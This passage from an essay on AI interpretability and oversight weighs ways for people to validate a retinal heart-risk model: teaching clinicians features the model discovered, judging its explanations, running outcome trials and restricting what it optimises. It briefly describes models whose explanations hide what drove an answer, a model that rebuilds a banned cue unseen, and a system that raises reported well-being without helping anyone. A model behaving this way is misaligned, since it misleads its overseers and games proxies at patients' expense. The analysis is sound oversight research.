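If people object to a feature because they don't understand it, one response is to teach it to them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They searched its internal representations for concepts that were absent from human games but that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles.

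The four players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. These figures would fit a test of 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the group's total rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, and the smallest improvement was one puzzle. There was no control group, so practice may account for some of the gain. Schut and colleagues called the human study preliminary when they published the work in 2025.

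The search kept only concepts that had already been successfully taught to a network, so the scores don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. And a player who finds the right move may have learned a different rule that gives the same answer on those puzzles.

VCHRI's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) describes a similar trial, in which researchers used a network to identify differences between male and female retinas and then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 non-experts. Both groups' accuracy at telling the two apart rose from 50%, which is chance, to about 66%. People can evidently learn some of the signal, but the networks described above do much better, and nobody has yet explained the rest of it.

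People can also learn a feature that nobody has described. Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, showed untrained people mammograms and told them after each answer whether they were right. The participants learned to detect signs of certain cancers better than chance. Someone trained this way can see the feature but may be no better able to predict when it will mislead.

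To use teaching, the clinic would train its doctors to recognize the vessel pattern behind the model's heart predictions, then let the model use the pattern once they could. The doctors would then notice some of the cases where the pattern fails. But the clinic would have to wait until somebody had found the pattern, and the model couldn't use any part of it that doctors never learned to see.

### Endorsing a feature after an explanation

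It would be quicker to show doctors an explanation and ask whether they accept it. *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* recommends this kind of check. Heat maps can help confirm that a retinal model is using plausible structures, such as vessels, rather than artifacts.

Vessels could carry information about age, smoking and sex as well as damage, so a heat map over them would probably satisfy the clinic's doctors even if the model had used them to reconstruct the banned cue. Explanations in words can also be misleading. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that a model's account of its reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer.

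An explanation is more valuable if it leads to a prediction that could fail. If the model is said to measure narrowed vessels, the clinic can widen the vessels in a photograph and see whether the score falls. The clinic can also check this on matched patients. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) matched men and women for age, ethnicity and severity of disease before comparing their retinas, which removes several other possible causes of a difference.

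### Judging behaviour

The clinic could instead ignore the features and run a trial, randomly assigning patients to referral with or without the model and counting the heart attacks in each group. Doctors discovered their mistakes about mastectomy and heart-rhythm drugs through such trials. The method works whether or not anybody understands the model, and it seems to provide the most persuasive evidence available to this clinic.

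The weakness of relying on a trial follows from goal ambiguity, since a good result covers only patients like those in the trial. A trial that excluded people with eye disease would provide little evidence about them, and a new camera could change the results for everyone. The clinic can reduce this risk by continuing to monitor outcomes. But monitoring is a poor substitute for foresight when a single failure would be catastrophic, which is a reason to hold more powerful systems to a stricter standard than a referral tool.

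### Restricting only what the system values

The last alternative lets the system use any feature to predict what will happen, and requires people to understand and endorse only the outcomes it aims for. The clinic's model could use the unexplained vessel pattern, but it would have to predict recorded heart attacks, and the clinic would choose referrals to prevent as many heart attacks as possible with a given number of tests. This separates the features a learner detects from those it pursues, as CoinRun seemed to require.

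It suits the clinic better than a ban on invisible features would, because people care about heart attacks and can usually confirm them without the model. Training on later heart attacks instead of doctors' diagnoses also removes much of the ambiguity between having a disease and being diagnosed with it. Some ambiguity remains because the clinic's records missed heart attacks in women, so a model that predicted those records perfectly would send too few women for tests.

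The clinic would have to correct the outcome data, perhaps by giving a sample of women the full set of tests whatever their score. It would also have to decide whether it objected to using sex because of the records or because of fairness. If the records were the only problem, it could lift the ban once it had fixed them. A fairness objection would remain, so the clinic would need to restrict the model's inputs or decisions as well as its aim.

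This approach is harder to apply when people can't check the outcome. If the clinic wanted to maximize patients' well-being, it would have to rely on what patients reported, and a system good at raising reported well-being might not make anyone better off. This is the same problem as in the example of the diamond and the camera, but here it arises in the part of the system that people were supposed to understand.
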